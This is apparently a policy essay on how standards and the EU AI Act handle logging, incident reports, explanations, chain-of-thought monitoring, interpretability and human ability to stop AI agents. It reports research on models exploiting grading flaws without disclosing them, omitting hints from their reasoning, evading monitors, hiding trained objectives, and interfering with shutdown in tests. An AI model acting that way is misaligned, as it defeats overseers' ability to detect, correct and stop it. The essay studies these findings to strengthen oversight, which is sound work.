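If someone alters entry 57, its code and every later code stop matching. An intruder could recalculate all of those codes, so the program should send the latest one to an outside party every minute or so. This protects existing entries, but it cannot reveal an action that the program never recorded.

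**Chains of agents.** Suppose the shop's agent asks a hosting company's agent for more space, and that agent asks a third firm's agent to clear old backups. Each company logs its own part and has little reason to show that log to the others. To combine the logs, the companies need a shared reference number that travels with the request, and clocks that agree. If one clock is three seconds slow, a cancellation sent two seconds after a deletion can appear to have come first. ISO/IEC's draft recommends a common format for timestamps, but a standard for a single system cannot oblige the next company to pass on the reference number. It is also unsettled which company is responsible for what. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, slides from the US standards institute's May 2026 workshop, lists a panel on who should do what when agents are involved.

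The log has to contain the system's actual output, because a record of the inputs and settings may not be enough to recreate it. The same model can give different answers to the same text. Many systems deliberately choose among likely tokens at random, and even without that, rounding can make a result depend on the order in which numbers are added. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A busy server may change the order from one minute to the next, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks, after which the texts diverge. The provider may also have withdrawn that version of the model before an investigator can rerun it.

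### What a complete log leaves open

Suppose the shop has solved all these problems. Its log shows that the agent read the rule about keeping the old copy, read "finished with warnings", and deleted the old database anyway. The agent may have lost track of the rule, taken the warning as harmless, or given more weight to the engineer's instruction to "remove what is no longer needed". The log fits all three explanations. It may also contain the reasoning that the model wrote out along the way, but whether such text is evidence of the model's motives is disputed.

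Replaying the task can narrow down the cause. If the shop repeats it 100 times on a test server and the agent deletes the database seven times, the true rate for that set-up is probably between 3% and 14%, so the accident was not a fluke. If the shop then removes the engineer's phrase and sees no deletions in another 100 runs, the phrase probably contributed. The log makes this experiment possible, but the evidence about the cause comes from the experiment.

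Other causes lie outside the system. The recorders on the 737 MAX showed what MCAS did, but investigators had to read Boeing's documents and question people to learn why it relied on one sensor. Investigators at the shop would likewise have to ask why nobody withdrew the agent's permissions and who decided that silence meant approval. Standards for logging should therefore go together with duties to keep design records, test results and minutes of decisions.

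### Incident reports and who may read the logs

Because a log stays with the company that holds it, others rely on incident reports to learn what went wrong. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that existing databases of AI incidents lack detail and a common structure, which makes it hard to spot the same fault at several companies.

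ISO/IEC 25870 is meant to provide that structure. It began with 29 data elements from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the working draft had 36 by May 2026, according to *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* by Garris, its project editor. The elements cover administrative details, the incident and its harm, the AI system, and the analysis of what happened. The draft deliberately leaves open who must report, to whom, and when. Publication is planned for October 2027. ETSI has published its own format in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), with a common container for the data in a second part. If both formats become widely used, reports will have to be converted between them.

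Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must notify the national authority of a serious incident as soon as it has established a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadline is shorter for the most serious cases. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Separate laws cover reports by the developers of the most capable models.

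These duties apply only after harm has occurred. ISO/IEC's definition of an incident also includes events that could have caused harm, so the format would still cover the shop's deletion if a safeguard had blocked it. Such near misses are valuable because they are more common than accidents and people can describe them with less fear of blame. American pilots report theirs to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that they report promptly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine such schemes in safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions for AI.

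Access to the logs themselves is narrower. The provider and the deployer can each read the logs they hold. Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, an authority can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, but only those under the provider's control. If the system runs on a customer's own servers, the provider may have none. According to the summary of ISO/IEC 24970 in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an organisation's own rules determine who may read, write or delete logs, and third parties need permission and must guarantee secure storage.

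The largest difference from aviation is who investigates. After a serious incident, the EU AI Act requires the provider to investigate its own system and cooperate with the authorities. The provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. But the Act doesn't set up an independent accident board, and its article on serious incidents doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. Another company that runs the same agent with the same approval rule might never hear of the shop's accident.

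## Can a standard require an account of why a model acted?

The log at the online shop showed that the agent read a rule against deleting the old database and then deleted it. A standard can oblige the provider to supply a reason. The reason is useful only if it matches what happened inside the model, which is hard to check. The word "transparency" adds to the confusion, because people use it for four different things:

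- documentation, such as a description of what the agent is for and where it tends to fail
- an explanation given to a user, such as the agent's reply when the engineer asks why it deleted the database
- the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, known as its chain of thought
- measurement of the activations inside the network while it works.

Documentation describes how a system works in general, so it cannot show why the system took a particular action. A language model can be asked to explain an action afterward, but it can produce a fluent explanation whatever the cause was. Written reasoning comes before the action and influences it, because the model reads its own text as it generates more. The model's activations are the calculation itself, but nobody can interpret them directly.

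### What the existing texts ask for

IEEE 7001 goes furthest towards requiring explanations. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action and meaningful to the person receiving it. It names five groups who need such information: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. Abbreviated for robots, two of the scales are:

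| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
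| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

A designer picks a level for each group according to the risk, and should justify not going higher. In one worked example, a maker of hospital vacuum cleaners leaves out level 4 for investigators because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, the shop's agent should have level 4.

The standard has two weaknesses. First, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues do call a bare statement of compliance misleading. Second, the assessor checks only whether a feature is demonstrably present. Almost any chatbot would pass a check for a "why did you just do that?" function, because it will answer the question. The definition requires honesty, but the levels include no test for it. The drafters also left open whether a neural network is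 transparent if people can inspect every part and still not understand its behaviour.

Two newer international documents supply vocabulary and methods. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), numbered 12792, lists the information that someone might disclose about a system's social and environmental context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets. The list includes working conditions, carbon footprint, precluded uses and access to internal elements. It helps a buyer and a supplier mean the same thing by "functional limitations", but it is mostly about documentation. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), numbered TS 6254, sorts methods of explanation by audience, completeness, depth and technique. One technique is to have the model generate a rationale alongside its answer. ISO's abstract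 for TS 6254 presents these as methods that "can be used", so a provider chooses among them.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a bank could describe without knowing how its model reached a score. The European standard meant to add detail to Article 13, prEN 18229-2, was still under development in July 2026,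 according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) proposes that such standards let affected people, courts and civil society groups request test results and explanations, which would widen access to the explanations without making them more accurate.

### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

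In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, they trained a model in six settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the marking. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

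These results count against treating a model's written reasoning as a reliable account of why it acted. But a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that written reasoning is far more informative when the task is too hard to do without it. The model then uses the text as working memory, so the steps that matter have to appear there. In the paper's tests, models needed substantial help to write such reasoning without revealing what they were doing.

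Written reasoning can therefore be useful evidence even when it is a poor explanation. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the actions and 95% when it also saw the reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than an earlier model to produce outputs that were misleading relative to its reasoning. Making that comparison required access to the reasoning as well as the outputs. However, Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

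In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described chain-of-thought monitoring as promising, imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Its fragility became measurable within about a year.

### How quickly are models becoming harder to monitor?

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This is observability applied to agents, with no guarantee that the full state can be recovered. In May 2026, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced an AISI report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight could degrade. AISI published measurements that December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical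 report behind them, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Researchers have measured how much a model can do without writing anything down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and found that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 by the end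 of the decade.

This weakens the argument from necessity. If a model doesn't need to write to do mathematics that takes a person half an hour, it doesn't need to write down the steps that matter in many shorter tasks.

AISI also instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, the test shows what models can do when told to, and the report has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use.

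Developers report the same trend. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, records a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. Tomek Korbak, by then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that reading the reasoning is a core part of the company's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now". OpenAI's safety documentation adds that the findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also says that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, the evidence that they are safer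 increasingly has to come from sources other than their reasoning.

In research at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of the decline in monitorability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that predict text better after their first stage of training can do more without written reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect the decline to continue as models become more capable. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning, and sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

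### What can measurement inside the network show?

The simplest tool is a probe, a linear formula that turns activations into a score for one feature. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues fitted one to Llama-3.3-70B using simple pairs of honest and dishonest statements, then tested it on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive ones, but the researchers still judged it insufficient as a defence.

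A 1% false-alarm rate is high for a busy system. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, the probe catches at least 95 of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar material. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, found that existing designs performed badly on inputs much longer than those they were trained on. They developed better designs, and Google now uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini.

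Sparse features are an attempt to do without labels chosen in advance. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each set of activations $h$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

They then look at which texts activate each direction and give it a name, such as "Texas" or "flattery". Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested such tools in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that rated its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated. Three had the weights and the training data and identified the aim within 90 minutes. The fourth could only query the model and failed. The successful teams also used behavioural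 tests and searched the training data, so their success cannot be attributed to sparse features alone. It is stronger evidence for giving auditors access than for any one tool. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in the same month that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes restricted to sparse features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

Circuit tracing follows how features affect one another on the way to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their trace ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step was real. They also had the model add 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated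 the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model instead described carrying the one, as schools teach it, and that reply would pass level 3 of IEEE 7001 for users.

The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it was tried on, and analyzing a short prompt took hours. An investigator could use it on one suspicious step of the shop's 200, but nobody could meet a standard that required a complete trace for every decision.

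### Three requirements an auditor could test

If a standard cannot require a true account, it can require evidence that the available accounts reveal problems. For example, it could set a minimum detection rate for planted cases. Suppose an evaluator adds 300 sessions to the agent's ordinary work, each containing something the monitor should catch, such as the use of a permission that the task does not need. If the monitor catches 270, its true detection rate for cases of that kind is probably between 86% and 93%. AISI similarly checked a monitor for cheating against examples that people had identified by hand, and it therefore treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test six claims, including that monitors cover every internal use, that they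 would detect a rogue agent, and that they can be trusted. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot of such evaluations.

A monitor that flags everything would catch all 300, so the standard also needs a limit on false alarms. Developers will tune their monitors to any cases they have seen, so the evaluator has to write new ones each time and keep them secret. A harder problem is that planted cases contain only what evaluators can imagine and may be more obvious than real ones, so the measured rate is best read as an upper limit. Reviewing alarms would be the main expense. A company with 100,000 sessions a day and a false-alarm rate of 1% has 1,000 alarms a day to review, which takes about twenty people at ten minutes each. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reply can help. This requires more computation.

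A standard could also forbid developers to train models in ways that make the models' reasoning less informative. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it went on cheating but largely stopped mentioning it. Banning all training that makes reasoning less informative would be unworkable, though, because Wang, Low and colleagues identified ordinary progress in predicting text as one of the causes. A narrower, practical rule would forbid rewards or penalties based on the content of the reasoning and require developers to disclose every exception. An auditor could check compliance against the training code and records. But a developer could comply and still change the reasoning by training hard on the final answers, since the same weights produce both. The rule also has a commercial drawback, because raw reasoning may be rude or reveal private data.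 Developers could avoid most of this problem by showing users a cleaned-up summary and giving monitors the original.

The least burdensome requirement is a duty to report when monitorability falls. OpenAI already measures monitorability and voluntarily published the drop for Astra. Without fixed tests, a developer could change the questions between versions or report an average that hides a steep fall in one area, so an outside body should choose the tests. As with the sepsis program, the tests should compare each model with an early version as well as the previous one. Developers must also be required to measure monitorability, or they will have a reason not to. A fall must have a consequence, such as limiting the model's permissions until its developer shows that other safeguards make up for the loss.

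### Should opaque models be kept out of high-stakes uses?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, would go further. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation produced by a separate method cannot always match the original model, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right for 90% of cases misleads people about the rest, and they cannot tell which those are. She also disputes that opaque models are more accurate, at least for data in neat columns with meaningful labels. For example, a three-line rule that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of previous offences was about as accurate on data from Florida as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that courts used. A defendant can check the three-line rule for mistakes. Winter makes a related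 argument in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), that making advanced models more capable must not make them harder to scrutinise.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium is still uncertain, but they relied on evidence that the drugs helped. London argues that medical theories have often been wrong, so a plausible mechanism can be worse evidence than a careful trial. A patient would reasonably prefer an opaque scanner program that misses 5% of tumours to one whose reasoning can be followed but that misses 10%.

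I would not expect either argument to settle the matter for all systems, and they conflict less than they seem to.

Rudin's argument for readable models applies where one performs about as well as an opaque model, as is often the case in credit scoring and parole decisions. A standard for those uses could fairly require the provider to build a readable model and to justify any opaque alternative. No readable model can yet write software or hold a conversation, so the same rule would ban language models from such work.

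London's comparison with drugs depends on clinical trials. A drug is the same substance in every packet, doctors give it for a stated condition, and its maker has tested it on patients and recorded the outcomes. A fixed program that reads breast scans can be tested in the same way, though few authorised medical devices have been. No trial could cover the tasks of a general-purpose agent because they vary too much. When reliability is unproven, people need another way to notice errors, so a fall in monitorability matters most for the agents with the widest range of tasks.

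The shop can also let an opaque model propose deleting a database while a short, readable program decides whether the deletion goes ahead, using conditions such as "a person has checked the new copy". Anyone could then read why the shop's system allowed the deletion, even though nobody would know why the model proposed it.

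## How should people be able to stop an AI system or take over from it?

A program that checks every deletion can block only the mistakes its conditions describe. Someone has to be able to halt the agent or take over its work before other mistakes cause damage. Engineers have long known how to stop machines that become harmless once they lose power. An AI agent is harder to stop safely because it may be partway through a task that is dangerous to abandon, and it may act faster than anyone can react.

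### Taking control and giving it back

TS 8200, the ISO/IEC specification on controllability, divides control into parts that engineers can design and test separately. A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can intervene, such as a switch or a function that accepts commands. The online shop's server agent might have four: a pause command, the service that grants its permissions, the program that passes its commands to the servers, and the servers' power switch. The span of control is the subset of control points that serves a particular purpose. The span the engineer needs to cancel a deletion includes the pause command and the program that passes on commands, but not the power switch, because cutting the power could damage the database.

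ISO/IEC also let a controller use functions that designers built for other purposes. For example, a controller can stop an agent by revoking its password. A purpose-built control is usually better, because its designers have had to consider what happens to work in progress.

A controller engages control by taking over a set of control points and disengages by releasing them. Neither step changes what the system is doing. Suppose a night engineer hands over control of an AI agent to a colleague. If the first engineer releases the controls before the second has taken them, nobody can pause the agent until the second does. If both hold them, one may restart a job that the other has just paused. ISO/IEC mention that an engagement can include a confirmation. A standard should require this for agents that can do damage within seconds.

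When the engineer takes over from the agent, they may not know how much of a database move is complete. When the agent resumes, it may rely on outdated information about the servers because the engineer has changed them by hand. Each handover therefore has to pass on the current state of the system as well as the authority to act.

Intervening in an AI system takes time, energy and other resources, and it affects the surroundings. If pausing the agent ruins a night's work, engineers will hesitate to do it. The proposal for TS 8200, reproduced by the AI Standards Hub, called for transfers of control "within reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits". The published introduction keeps those limits but adds the word "ideally". An auditor can't measure "reasonable", so the shop would have to set its own numerical limits.

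The controls on a system that keeps learning can become outdated, and TS 8200 has separate requirements for such systems. After an update, for example, the model might start delegating work to background programs that the pause command does not reach. The controller needs at least a way to stop the system's learning as well as its actions, an earlier set of weights to restore, and a new test of the controls after each significant update.

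Nobody can test stopping an AI system from every state it could be in, even if its model is frozen. ISO/IEC accept that a deep learning system can always have states its designers have not identified, because the designers cannot determine all its outputs in advance. But TS 8200 treats the control mechanism as a separate system from the AI, which helps because a switch that cuts off the agent's access to the servers works the same way whatever the model is computing.

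ISO/IEC's draft 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends TS 8200 and covers monitoring as well as control. ISO/IEC began the project in August 2023, and the comment period on the draft ended in February 2026. Because the document is guidance, it sets no requirements that a company could fail in an audit.

### Article 14 and the draft European standard

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in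 a safe state.

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider builds oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to put in place. The deployer appoints people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspends use if risks or malfunctions appear. VDE adds that providers must build in constraints that the system cannot override. The Act puts this in its preamble, with the words "where appropriate", so providers have more freedom than VDE's wording suggests. Such constraints may be the most important safeguard for an agent with administrator rights.

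Article 14 sets no reaction times, but it is much more specific about remote biometric identification. This is the one case where it requires approval beforehand instead of relying on someone to intervene later. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

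The detail is supposed to come from prEN 18229-3, which CEN put out for comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. Human oversight was originally going to share a document with logging, and VDE still described that plan in February. While it waited for the European standards, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published interim advice in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025).

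The draft connects oversight to the provider's risk analysis, with clauses on identifying risk scenarios, the timeframe for reacting, and selecting and documenting measures. CEN sorts the measures into three categories. In retrospective review, people examine what the system has already done. A recruiter might check a sample of rejected applications every week, which is adequate if the company can still invite a wrongly rejected candidate. In alert-triggered intervention, a person steps in when the system or a monitor raises an alarm, so the measure depends on a reliable alarm. In continuous monitoring, someone watches the system the whole time it runs. This can catch problems that no alarm covers, but it is expensive and hard to sustain.

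The draft also has requirements for four intervention functions. In a recruitment program and the shop's agent, they could work like this:

| Function | Recruitment program | Server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | The recruiter ignores a candidate's score | The engineer rejects a proposed deletion |
| Override | The recruiter puts a low-scoring candidate on the shortlist | The engineer changes the agent's plan so that it keeps the old database |
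| Reverse | The company withdraws a rejection and reopens the application | The engineer restores deleted records from a backup |
| Move to a safe state | The program stops ranking and sends all applications to staff | The agent completes or undoes the current move, then stops |

The first two functions must come before the output takes effect. Reversal works afterwards, but only if the effect can be undone. The last can limit further damage if the designers have identified a safe state and the system can reach it in time.

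### When a person is too slow

Suppose the shop's agent starts deleting current orders by mistake, at 100 records a second. Staff can rebuild up to 1,000 records from payment data, so after 10 seconds the loss becomes permanent. A monitor takes 4 seconds to detect the problem, the engineer takes 30 to understand the alert and decide, and the stop command takes 1 second to work:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} = 4 + 30 + 1 = 35 \text{ seconds}$$

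By then the agent has deleted 3,500 records. Better detection can't solve the problem, because deciding and stopping would take 31 seconds even after an instant alert. To meet the deadline, the engineer would have to decide within 5 seconds. The shop loses the orders even though it has a working stop button and a competent person to press it.

The European draft has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The shop's arithmetic shows when such a clause is needed, and the provider then has several replacements to choose from:

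| Replacement | What happens in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The engineer spends the 30 seconds before any record is deleted | The agent has to wait, and the engineer may approve without reading |
| Rate limit | At 25 deletions a second, the agent removes 875 records in 35 seconds | Legitimate large jobs take four times as long |
| Restricted permissions | The agent's account cannot delete current orders | Someone else has to do it when it is necessary |
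| Automatic fallback | The monitor stops the agent after 5 seconds, with 500 records lost | False alarms interrupt good work |

Rate limits and automatic fallback work only if the monitor detects the mistake. Prior approval and restricted permissions don't depend on detection, so they are the better choice when the harm would be irreversible. The shop could also combine these controls by withholding permission to delete current orders, requiring approval to delete a whole database, and using a rate limit for everything else.

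The 30 seconds also assume that the engineer is free. The draft has a clause on overload and conflict, and overload can set in suddenly. If alerts arrive at random, each takes $s$ seconds to handle, and the engineer is busy for a fraction $\rho$ of the time, then the average wait before the engineer even looks at an alert is

$$W = \frac{\rho s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

If each agent raises an alert every ten minutes on average, an engineer with 8 agents is busy 40% of the time, and alerts wait about 10 seconds. With 16 agents, the engineer is busy 80% of the time and the wait is 60 seconds. The average response then takes 95 seconds in all. In that time, an agent limited to 25 deletions a second can delete 2,375 records. With 20 agents, the engineer cannot keep up. A standard should therefore require providers to measure response times under a realistic workload and to plan for slow responses as well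 as the average one.

Safety engineers already make calculations of this kind for machinery. ISO's *Positioning of safeguards with respect to the approach of the human body* (2024) bases where safeguards go on how fast people move. If a light barrier stops a press in half a second and a worker approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the barrier must be at least 0.8 metres from the danger, plus allowances for things like reaching through it. An inspector can check this with a stopwatch and a tape measure. A provider could work out in the same way how long an agent's action must wait before it takes effect.

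The car industry has also had to deal with slow human reactions. ISO 26262, its main standard for electronic safety, rates how controllable a hazard is by whether the driver can react in time. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that these ratings assume an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly to a vehicle that drives itself. They propose instead rating the vehicle's own fallback capability and its predictability, meaning how well other people can anticipate what it will do.

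Cars that drive themselves for a while and then ask the driver to take over fall between the two. An ISO technical report (2018) gives measures of how well people regain control from automation. The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping also requires the car to have a fallback, so that safety does not depend on the driver's response alone. If the driver has not responded 10 seconds after the request, the car can begin to bring itself to a stop.

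### A simple backup for a complicated system

Aviation has a general design for such fallbacks, called runtime assurance. ASTM F3269, a standard from the American body ASTM International, describes it for aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way. The complex function, which may be a neural network, flies the aircraft in normal conditions. A separate monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety boundary. If it is, a switch transfers control to a backup that does something simple, such as levelling off or landing.

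The monitor, the switch and the backup must be simple enough for engineers to verify by established methods. Engineers can then verify the complex function less thoroughly, because the other parts are meant to catch its dangerous errors. This avoids much of the traceability problem that machine learning causes in aviation, because engineers can show that the aircraft will stay inside the boundary without explaining each weight.

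The monitor has to act early. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. The monitor and switch together need half a second, and the backup can slow the drone by 4 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 4} = 60 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor must therefore hand over at least 60 metres before the edge, and earlier to allow for wind and errors in the measured position. At 30 metres per second, this minimum is about 128 metres.

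The US Air Force uses the same idea, but a human pilot takes the place of the complex function. A system on its F-16 fighters compares the predicted flight path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. The system has saved more than ten pilots since 2014, some of whom had lost consciousness.

Two conditions make this possible. A simple program can check the boundary, because altitude and position are measurable and the terrain is known. The aircraft also has a safe state that the backup can reach from any point where it might take over. The shop's agent meets both conditions for some of its work. The program that checks its deletions is short enough to verify, and refusing a deletion leaves everything as it was.

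Other work has no such boundary. If the agent also answers customers, one rule might be that it must not mislead them, but no short program can recognise a misleading sentence. The shop could use another language model as the monitor, which might catch many cases but would be as hard to verify as the first. The rule against leaking personal data is only slightly easier to check. A program can search for card numbers, but it will miss a number that the agent has written out in words.

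An AI system may also have no safe state to stop in. An agent negotiating with a supplier may let a contract lapse if it stops replying. An agent that orders medicines for a hospital can't safely stop unless someone takes over the ordering. The designers of a general-purpose agent can't choose a safe state for each task in advance, because nobody has listed its tasks.

A standard could let an agent take consequential actions alone only where the provider can state a checkable boundary and show that a backup reaches a safe state. Other consequential actions would need a person's approval. This would rule out some useful automation, but it would also give providers a reason to divide an agent's work into parts that a simple monitor can check.

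### Stopping can do harm

Suppose the agent handles a customer's order by charging the card and then reserving the goods. If the engineer stops it between the two steps, the customer has paid but no goods are reserved. TS 8200 includes a solution from database engineering, the atomic operation, which a system performs either completely or not at all. If both steps take place in one database, the programmer can combine them into one atomic operation, so that an interruption cancels both. But the charge takes place in the card company's systems, so the shop needs a further step to refund the payment.

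Where an operation cannot be atomic, the designers have to decide whether an agent stopped at each point should abandon the operation, finish it or undo it. ISO/IEC suggest that a system that fails to reach its target state can return to its original one, but warn that some side effects are irreversible. An auditor could test the design by interrupting each type of operation at 50 random moments and inspecting the resulting state.

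Finishing cleanly takes time, and the harm may continue until the agent is done. If the agent needs five more minutes to complete a database move but is sending customer data to the wrong address, the engineer should be able to cut it off at once, even if that damages the database. Machinery standards already distinguish between cutting power immediately and slowing the machine under control before cutting power. An agent needs both kinds of stop, clearly labelled, and the engineer needs to know what state each will leave the system in.

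Designers must also decide how a stopped system starts again. Under ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops on machinery, resetting the stop button must not by itself restart the machine. MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the override switches. An AI agent should stay stopped until an authorised person restarts it, even if another program sends it a new task.

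Designers can also underestimate the harm of doing nothing. ISO/IEC's example of a system that fails but remains safe is a credit program that wrongly blocks a loan. This failure protects the lender, but the applicant may lose a home. The European draft on risk management counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so a provider could not assume that refusal is always safe.

### Can a standard test willingness to be stopped?

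All these designs have to work even if the model doesn't cooperate, because in tests some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, sets rules for the model's own behaviour. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as the education technology magazine *THE Journal* reported. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code is a company policy, so Microsoft can change it. An outside auditor would still need a way to tell whether a model complies.

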